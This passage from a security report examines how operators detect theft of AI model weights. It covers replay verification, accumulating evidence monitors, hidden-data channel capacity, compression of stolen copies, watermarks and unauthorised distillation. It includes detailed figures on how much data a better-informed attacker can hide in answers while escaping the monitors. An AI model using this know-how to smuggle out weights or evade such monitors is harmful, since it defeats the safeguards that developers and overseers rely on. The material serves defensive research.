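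Commercial services may be noisier than the machines in these experiments. When the method's developers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers branched at about 5 percent of the points in the text. With Llama-3.1-8B on a machine they controlled, the figure was 0.2 percent.

### What the operator has to trust

Replay verification depends on several parts of the system that the intruder must not control.

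| Assumption | What could happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The trusted server runs the right model and code | It approves altered answers |
| The log contains what customers actually received | The intruder logs an honest answer and sends a different one |
| Nobody can predict or influence the sample | The intruder alters only answers that the operator won't check |
| The intruder can't choose the seeds | Answers carry hidden data and still match the replay |
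| Data can't leave by another route | The intruder avoids the answers altogether |

Logging at a separate gateway keeps the log away from an intruder on the inference server. Cankaya and colleagues also propose a device at the edge of the datacentre that calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the data passing through. Any change to the data would change the hash, so an auditor can later check whether a logged answer matches the one that left the datacentre. The device also releases messages on a fixed schedule and overwrites unused space in their headers, which closes most other hidden channels.

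The design is meant for international agreements, under which one country might inspect another's datacentre. The two sides don't have to trust the same processor, because each can watch the device's output through a passive splitter in the optical cable. A company worried about intruders could use the same fingerprints to check its own logs. The design still needs testing in practice.

The trusted server is also a target, since it holds a copy of the weights. But it only has to report the results of its checks, so its outbound link can be extremely slow. It also needs little computing power. The method's developers estimate that one checking GPU per 200,000 GPUs serving customers could detect tampering with near certainty if at least 1 percent of answers are altered.

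### How much the first detector left usable

The developers tested replay verification on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Their detector labels a token safe if ordinary rounding could plausibly explain it. Any other token is labeled suspicious if it was among the model's first few choices, and dangerous if it ranked lower.

The researchers calculated the most data that any attacker could hide within the detector's limits, but did not build an attack. They assumed that the accomplice outside also knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5 percent of the channel, while the detector falsely flagged fewer than 0.01 percent of harmless tokens. A copy that would otherwise take one day would therefore take more than 200 days.

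That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because its baseline is gibberish that a text filter would catch. Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5 percent into about 0.1 bits per token, which is only about 20 times slower than the 2 bits per token assumed above for fluent text. However, a real attacker would probably know less than the calculation assumes and so hide less data.

A false-alarm rate of one per 10,000 tokens would flag about 5 percent of harmless 500-token answers. If a service generated a trillion tokens a day in answers of that length, checking one answer in 10,000 would produce about 10,000 false alarms daily. A security team can't investigate each of them, so it needs a way to combine the evidence from many answers.

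### Adding up evidence across answers

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, built such a monitor from an e-process, the type of running evidence score mentioned in the section on slow copying. It evaluates whole answers. The simplest sign of tampering is any token that differs from the replay, but 41 to 87 percent of harmless answers contained one, depending on the model. The monitor therefore also tracks six stricter signs, which count a difference only if the prescribed token had won by more than a set margin.

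The operator first measures how often each sign appears in harmless answers and sets a cautious upper limit, q, on that rate. Each sign has its own score, which starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

A is 1 if the answer shows the sign and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor sets λ using only earlier answers. It is zero unless the observed rate is above q, in which case it increases with the difference, up to a maximum. The alarm goes off when the average of the seven scores reaches 200.

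In an invented example, q is 20 percent, and the sign has appeared in half of the answers so far. The monitor's rule sets λ to 1.875, so an answer with the sign multiplies the score by 2.5 and one without it multiplies the score by 0.625. If the server is honest and the true rate is 20 percent, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, and the score has no tendency to grow. If the sign keeps appearing in half of the answers, the score typically grows by 25 percent per answer. After about 32 answers, it can reach 1,400, which is enough to set off the alarm by itself.

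As in Wald's test, an honest server's score has at most a 0.5 percent chance of ever reaching 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add another 0.5 percent for the chance that the operator set one of the limits too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs.

The tests covered four open models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. They included one attacker who didn't know the seeds and a better informed one who did and could make its changes look more like rounding differences. The last column gives the share of the better informed attacker's streams that the monitor caught, at three rates of hidden data.

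| Model | Harmless tokens that differ on replay | Median answers before the less informed attacker is caught | Better informed attacker caught (hidden bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40 percent | 6 | 0 percent (0.007), 46 percent (0.018), 100 percent (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55 percent | 9 | 6 percent (0.010), 100 percent (0.026), 100 percent (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75 percent | 10 | 0 percent (0.010), 0 percent (0.024), 2 percent (0.046) |
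| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65 percent | 14 | 0 percent (0.007), 0 percent (0.017), 0 percent (0.030) |

The monitor caught the less informed attacker in every stream and raised no alarms on harmless streams. That attacker also hid more data, 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, which made it easier to detect. The better informed attacker almost entirely escaped detection on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two mixture-of-experts models. Their harmless answers differ from the replay three to four times as often as the other models' answers do, sometimes by wide margins, which makes hidden data harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause.

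The earlier three-class detector did badly in the same tests. It raised an alarm on at least 98 percent of the harmless streams and on none of the less informed attacker's streams, whose tokens it classed as suspicious instead of dangerous. The detector's developers had left the operator to decide when to raise an alarm, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set it to do so at the first dangerous token. The harmless streams contained roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens each, so one false alarm per 10,000 tokens would have produced five or more per stream. The result is therefore mainly evidence against raising an alarm on a single token.

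### Would a longer watch catch more?

A real service sends far more than 250 answers, which may help the defender. Suppose a sign with a limit of 20 percent appears in 25 percent of a compromised server's answers. The score then grows by only about 0.7 percent per answer and needs around 980 answers to set off the alarm by itself. A test of 250 answers would usually miss this attacker, but a large service could check 980 very quickly.

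Waiting doesn't help if the attacker stays below the limit, because the score then doesn't tend to grow. The limits in these tests were loose because they came from only 125 harmless answers per model. By the paper's formula, even a sign that never appeared in those answers gets a limit of 5.6 percent, which would fall to 0.06 percent with 12,500 answers. A company with millions of logged answers could probably detect smaller amounts of hidden data than the table suggests.

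More data helps only if the harmless answers are representative of later ones. A new model, a different type of chip or a change in what customers ask can shift the normal rate, so the operator would have to measure it again. As with outbound traffic, the operator must also measure the baseline when the server is certainly clean. The tests also handled one request at a time, but a busy server processes many together, which often causes rounding differences.

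### How long a hidden copy takes

At 0.03 bits per token, a trillion tokens a day can hide 3.75 GB a day, so a 2 TB copy takes 533 days to send. The table gives the same calculation for other volumes and for the 0.1 bits per token that the first detector still allowed. All the figures are for a thief who controls every answer and whose accomplices receive all of them.

| Answer tokens per day | 2 TB at 0.03 bits per token | 2 TB at 0.1 bits per token |
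|---|---|---|
| 20 billion (one site in the earlier example) | 73 years | 22 years |
| 1 trillion | 533 days | 160 days |
| 4.6 trillion (the earlier estimate for Google's API) | 116 days | 35 days |
| 35 trillion (Cankaya and colleagues' worst case) | 15 days | 5 days |

The last row describes a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens a second continuously. At 0.1 bits per token, the cluster could leak 40 Mbit/s. Cankaya and colleagues conclude that hidden data in answers is by far the largest channel that their device would leave open. They estimate that faked hardware failures could signal only about 1,000 bits a day.

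In practice, most answers go to honest customers, who have no reason to pass them on. If accomplices received 1 percent of the answers, all the times in the table would be 100 times longer, and the shortest would be about 460 days. Accomplices would need very many accounts to receive much more than 1 percent, and the company could notice those accounts.

Secrets much smaller than the weights can be hidden in too few answers to give a monitor much evidence. A typical 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500 tokens at 0.03 bits per token, or 17 answers of 500 tokens, and a 3,000-byte page of research notes would take 1,600 such answers. A developer therefore can't rely on replay verification to protect keys and passwords, and should keep them off the inference servers where possible.

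### Reducing what remains

The most direct improvement is to remove the rounding differences. If the server and the replay always produce identical results, a single mismatch is evidence of a fault or an attack. This is possible if both use the same hardware and software and the calculation doesn't depend on which other requests the server is handling. An early version from the company Thinking Machines Lab made models about 60 percent slower. According to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek has since published software that does this for its V4 model, supposedly with little loss of speed.

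Many companies use several types of chip, however, and Karvonen and colleagues expect these companies to still need statistical checks. Cankaya and colleagues suggest logging which requests the server processed together, then repeating the calculation on identical hardware or imitating that hardware in software. Even with perfectly repeatable results, the operator would need a trustworthy log and a trusted server.

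Another option is to keep the seeds off the server that runs the model and have a separate machine hold them and make the final choice of token. A thief who controlled only the model's server would then be in the same position as the less informed attacker, whom the monitor caught within a few answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seeds would stay secret if an intruder took over the whole system.

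Services can also withhold the model's probabilities from customers, as some leading developers do. This would block both attacks in the tests, because they relied on an accomplice receiving the probabilities with the answer. Other attacks could still work from the text alone, but more slowly.

Replay verification also finds ordinary faults, so developers have a reason to adopt it even if they consider this kind of theft unlikely. Karvonen and colleagues could almost always tell within 300 tokens whether a server was running a model at 4-bit precision instead of the intended precision. They cite a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

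All these results are for text. A service that also sends images has a much larger channel to check, and detectors that score text tokens don't cover the images.

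## How much do smaller copies weaken these defences?

Smaller copies weaken these defences a great deal, because the copying times in the earlier sections depend on how many bytes a thief needs, which can be far fewer than the developer stores. Storing a model at 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 cuts its size to a quarter, with little loss on standard tests. In one experiment, researchers shrank a small model about 14-fold and restored most of its general-knowledge score with further training. Nobody has published such a result for a frontier model, and other tests suggest that heavy compression damages reasoning and tool use more than general knowledge.

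### Stored size and useful size

Developers often keep the same model at more than one precision. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B at about 56 GB at 16-bit precision and 31 GB at 8-bit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, mixes 4-bit and 8-bit precision and takes up 160 GB, an average of 4.5 bits per parameter. It would take up 568 GB at 16-bit precision.

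Engineers call this reduction in precision quantisation. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) describes it as the default way to serve large models, and cites evaluations in which going from 16 to 4 bits lowered scores on standard tests by only a point or two. Some developers now train their models to work at low precision. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K3, according to the model card on Hugging Face. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes 4-bit versions of Google's open models and a mobile format that mixes 2 and 4 bits. A public version of Kimi K3, *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, would be about 875 GB by the size formula, compared with 1.56 TB for the official files.

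An operator should therefore base its caps and alarms on the smallest useful copy. Suppose a company stores a one-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits (2 TB) and serves it at 4 bits (0.5 TB). If it calculates the exposure window from the size of the stored file, its estimate will be four times the actual window for a thief who takes the served version.

The same arithmetic limits what further compression can achieve. Researchers usually measure compression relative to 16 bits per weight, so a "16-fold" reduction would make a model already stored at 4 bits only four times smaller.

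### Shrinking a model and repairing it

A thief can compress a model further than a company trying to save money can, because the company needs the result to work immediately, while the thief can repair a badly damaged copy afterwards by training it on other machines. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tests how much smaller the copy can be as a result. The researchers compressed two open models from Alibaba and then trained them further, the smaller one on 1 billion tokens and the larger on 50 million. The table compares their scores on MMLU, where guessing earns about 25, with those from a leading compression method designed for serving models.

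| Model | Bits per parameter | Score after compression and repair | Score with the serving method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (original score 56.5) | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (original score 70.5) | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The main result is that the 1.15-bit version of the smaller model lost only 1.6 points. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, but 16 ÷ 1.15 is about 14, the figure used below. The extra training did not simply teach the model the answers, because a model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same training.

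The repair used one billion tokens, about 0.014 percent of the 7 trillion that Alibaba used to train the original. At the same proportion, repairing a model that cost $78 million to train, RAND's figure for GPT-4, would cost about $11,000. Nobody has tested whether so little training would be enough for a model of that size.

The larger model did much worse, losing 5 points at 3 bits and 22 at 1.5. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the experiment can't show whether it was harder to compress or just needed more repair training. The thief's approach had almost no advantage over the ordinary method at 2.26 bits and above.

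Even the best result misses some damage. The researchers also measured how well each model predicted ordinary web text, and the 1.15-bit model gave the correct next token about a third less probability, on average, than the original did.

### The 160-fold estimate

*Aggressive Compression* also suggests that Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, might shrink 160-fold to 0.1 bits per parameter, from 140 GB to less than 1 GB. The evidence is that the compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals on average. The researchers lacked the resources to test the model's abilities fully, and a small average error can still badly degrade the model if it falls on weights that strongly affect its output.

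They also found that larger models had smaller errors within Pythia, a family of open research models. If that trend continued, frontier models would be the easiest to compress. But the Pythia models were all trained on the same text, so the larger ones had less of it per parameter, which could explain the trend just as well. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that ten times as much training text makes the damage from low precision about 3.4 times as large in Pythia models. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Developers train frontier models on far more text than was used for Pythia, which probably makes them harder to compress than the trend suggests.

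A small file can also hold only a limited number of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If a model stored 2 bits per parameter, a copy at 1.15 bits would have to lose more than 40 percent of that knowledge, and one at 0.1 bits would have to lose 95 percent. Real models may store far less. A thief could restore common facts through training, or connect the model to a search engine.

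### Damage that general-knowledge tests miss

MMLU's questions are short, but much of a frontier model's value lies in long reasoning and in work with software tools. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and coding tests with general tests on compressed models that had not been repaired. At 3 bits, Qwen3-4B lost 5 to 27 points on reasoning and coding, depending on the compression method, but only 1 to 3 on general tests. The larger Qwen3-30B lost 0 to 10 points on reasoning and 2 to 4 on general tests. Most of the tests had only 100 questions, so small differences mean little.

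Damaged models may also cost more to run. With two of the four methods, the 3-bit version of Qwen3-4B wrote almost four times as many reasoning tokens as the original. For Qwen3-30B the increase was between 19 and 60 percent.

Tool use can fail abruptly when a model is quantized to fewer bits. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, gave three small models tasks in Polish that required several calls to a weather service. The best model completed 72 percent of the tasks at 3 bits and 4 percent at 2 bits, and the other two also collapsed between 3 and 2 bits. Performance can also drop at 4 bits. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which 4-bit models lost 1 to 3 percent on tool use but 10 to 15 percent on realistic applications.

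However, results at very low precision are improving. *BTC-LLM* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports compressing a 13-billion-parameter model to 0.8 bits per parameter with a loss of only 3.1 percent, though again on simple benchmarks.

A thief could repair some of this damage, so a stolen copy might perform better than the unrepaired models in these studies. The repair in *Aggressive Compression* used public text and instructions, which may not restore skills a developer taught through reinforcement learning on private tasks. The experiments also did not test long reasoning or tool use.

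### The effect on copying times

In its text-only example, *Aggressive Compression* assumes that the thief can shrink a 3.6 TB model 32-fold, to 0.5 bits per parameter. The paper calls this an extreme level that stresses its method. The time needed to steal the model falls from 6,000 days to about 188. If the daily discovery rate is 0.1 percent, the thief's chance of success rises from 0.2 to 83 percent.

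The next table adds two less extreme levels of compression. The last column uses the higher discovery rate of 0.57 percent a day, derived earlier from Mandiant's espionage cases.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the copy | Days needed | Success at 0.1 percent a day | Success at 0.57 percent a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,600 GB | 6,000 | 0.2 percent | Under 0.1 percent |
| 4 | 900 GB | 1,500 | 22 percent | Under 0.1 percent |
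| 1.15 | 259 GB | 431 | 65 percent | 9 percent |
| 0.5 | 113 GB | 188 | 83 percent | 34 percent |

With the higher discovery rate, the thief would probably fail even at the most extreme level of compression, but compression still raises the chance of success from almost zero to one in three.

These times shrink in proportion to the size of the copy. But against a monitor that adds up evidence over many days, the safe copying time falls with the square of the size, so a copy a quarter of the size needs a sixteenth of the time. The following table applies both rules to invented examples from earlier sections, assuming the 2 TB file holds weights at 16 bits.

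| Defence | 2 TB | Shrunk fourfold | Shrunk 14-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 80 GB a day, all of it available to the thief | 25 days | 6 days | 1.8 days |
| Replay checks that leave 0.03 hidden bits per token, at a trillion tokens a day | 533 days | 133 days | 38 days |
| Accumulating monitor, prediction error of 50 GB a day | 116 days | 7 days | Under a day |
| Accumulating monitor, prediction error of 3 GB a day | 88 years | 5.5 years | 164 days |

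Smaller copies most weaken the monitor with the larger prediction error. Once the copy shrinks 14-fold, the cap delays the thief longer than that monitor does, so an operator needs both. If the copy shrinks fourfold, the operator would have to predict ordinary traffic four times as accurately to restore the monitor's original 116 days. Matching traffic to the request log is the most promising way to do that.

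Compressing the weights can also offset the benefit of a tighter cap. Rinberg and colleagues' case for caps relies on weights being harder to compress than text, but they note that some researchers are looking for more compressible forms of the weights. In the earlier example, compressing customers' answers allowed a tighter cap, which lengthened the theft of 1,000 GB from 12.5 to 267 days. If those were 16-bit weights and the thief could shrink them 14-fold, the theft would take 19 days.

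The thief also has to compress the weights somewhere. Doing this on the compromised servers uses processor time and memory, which an operator may notice. *Aggressive Compression* leaves this load out of its calculations and suggests that an attacker could limit it. A thief who finds a low-precision copy already in use can skip the compression.

### Defences built into the weights

The same researchers tested three ways to change the weights themselves. In the first, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens while penalising patterns shared between its weights, because these patterns make a file compressible. This made the model only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, and the results were noisy. If the thief had to move 10 percent more data, the 188-day copy would take 206 days and its chance of success would fall from 83 to 81 percent.

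The second defence was to rearrange the weights periodically, as described in the section on split copies. An adaptive attacker could undo this, and it doesn't make the copy larger.

The third was a forensic watermark in the weights that identifies a particular copy. The researchers embedded a 128-bit message recording when the copy was in use and where, such as the datacentre or server. They spread the message over randomly chosen weights in one layer, with error correction so it would survive small changes. Embedding it took a tenth of a second on one GPU. They could still read the whole message after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens.

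A watermark allows a developer to discover a theft afterwards, if the developer gets hold of the stolen weights, but it doesn't slow the copying or raise an alarm. Investigators could use the watermark's message to work out which server's logs to search and for which dates, provided the company still has those logs. If every layer carried its own mark, they might be able to identify all the servers from which a copy was assembled.

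*Aggressive Compression* considers watermarks the most promising of the three defences because they need few resources and survive further training. The evidence for their durability is limited. Repairing the compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 800 times as much training text as the watermark test used, and heavy compression might also erase the watermark. The researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove it.

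### Greenblatt's later doubts and the growth of models

Greenblatt later became less optimistic about upload limits, partly because of compression. In the AI 2027 scenario, the leading American company closes many of its fast outbound links after a theft. Its next model fills about 10 TB at full precision, so stealing it would take more than three months, and China does not succeed again. Greenblatt guessed that China would probably have stolen the full weights a second time. Shrinking that model 14-fold would cut three months of copying at the same speed to about a week.

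Greenblatt gave two reasons: a trend towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and signs that stronger compression was possible, for example through distillation. A thief who already has a capable model might also need only part of the stolen one, and could try to transfer just the skills that reinforcement learning had added to it. Greenblatt was unsure how much of a future model's value would come from those skills rather than its original training on text.

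As models grow, their compressed copies also get larger, which helps these defences. Kimi K3's official files are not much larger than Kimi K2's because Moonshot moved from 8 bits to 4, but a thief could have taken a 4-bit copy of K2 too. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) is about 75 percent smaller than the 16-bit model, at roughly 0.5 TB. At 4 bits, the useful copy therefore tripled in size in about a year, to the 1.56 TB that Willison reported for K3. At that rate, models would need about two and a half years to offset a 14-fold reduction.

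Whether models keep growing depends partly on what developers want from them. Li tested 100 open models on obscure facts and found that models of a given size had not measurably improved over time. A developer who wants a more knowledgeable model therefore has to add parameters. For reasoning skills, however, Li cites an estimate that the model size needed for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months. A thief who mainly wants those skills may have less data to steal each year.

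### Distillation needs no copy of the weights

A company can also imitate a model without stealing any files by training another model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, distinguishes this authorised use from distillation without permission.

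American officials say unauthorised distillation is already widespread. In April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI went further and named companies. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies allege, for example, that Moonshot used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

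Limits on outbound data do little to stop someone from training a smaller copy on the model's answers. Ten billion tokens of plain text take up about 40 GB, or 2 percent of a 2 TB model, and the single site in the earlier examples sends customers twice that much text every day. The answers are also genuine replies to logged requests, so they pass both traffic matching and replay verification.

Sources disagree about how well distilled models perform. The Frontier Model Forum describes distillation as transferring abilities to smaller models "with minimal performance loss", while *Aggressive Compression* says that models distilled through queries alone usually perform much worse than the original. Access may explain the difference, since a developer distilling its own model can use the model's internal probabilities and as many answers as it likes. Compressed answers take up roughly 2 bits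 per token, so ten billion tokens contain only about 2.5 GB of information. That can teach another model particular skills, but it can't reproduce everything in a terabyte of weights.

Distillation passes through customer accounts, so its signs appear in account records. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large company. The agencies say the Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers and resellers to avoid detection at any single point. They therefore urge AI developers, cloud companies and resellers to combine their evidence, much as an operator pools traffic from many servers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that those answers are less useful for training.
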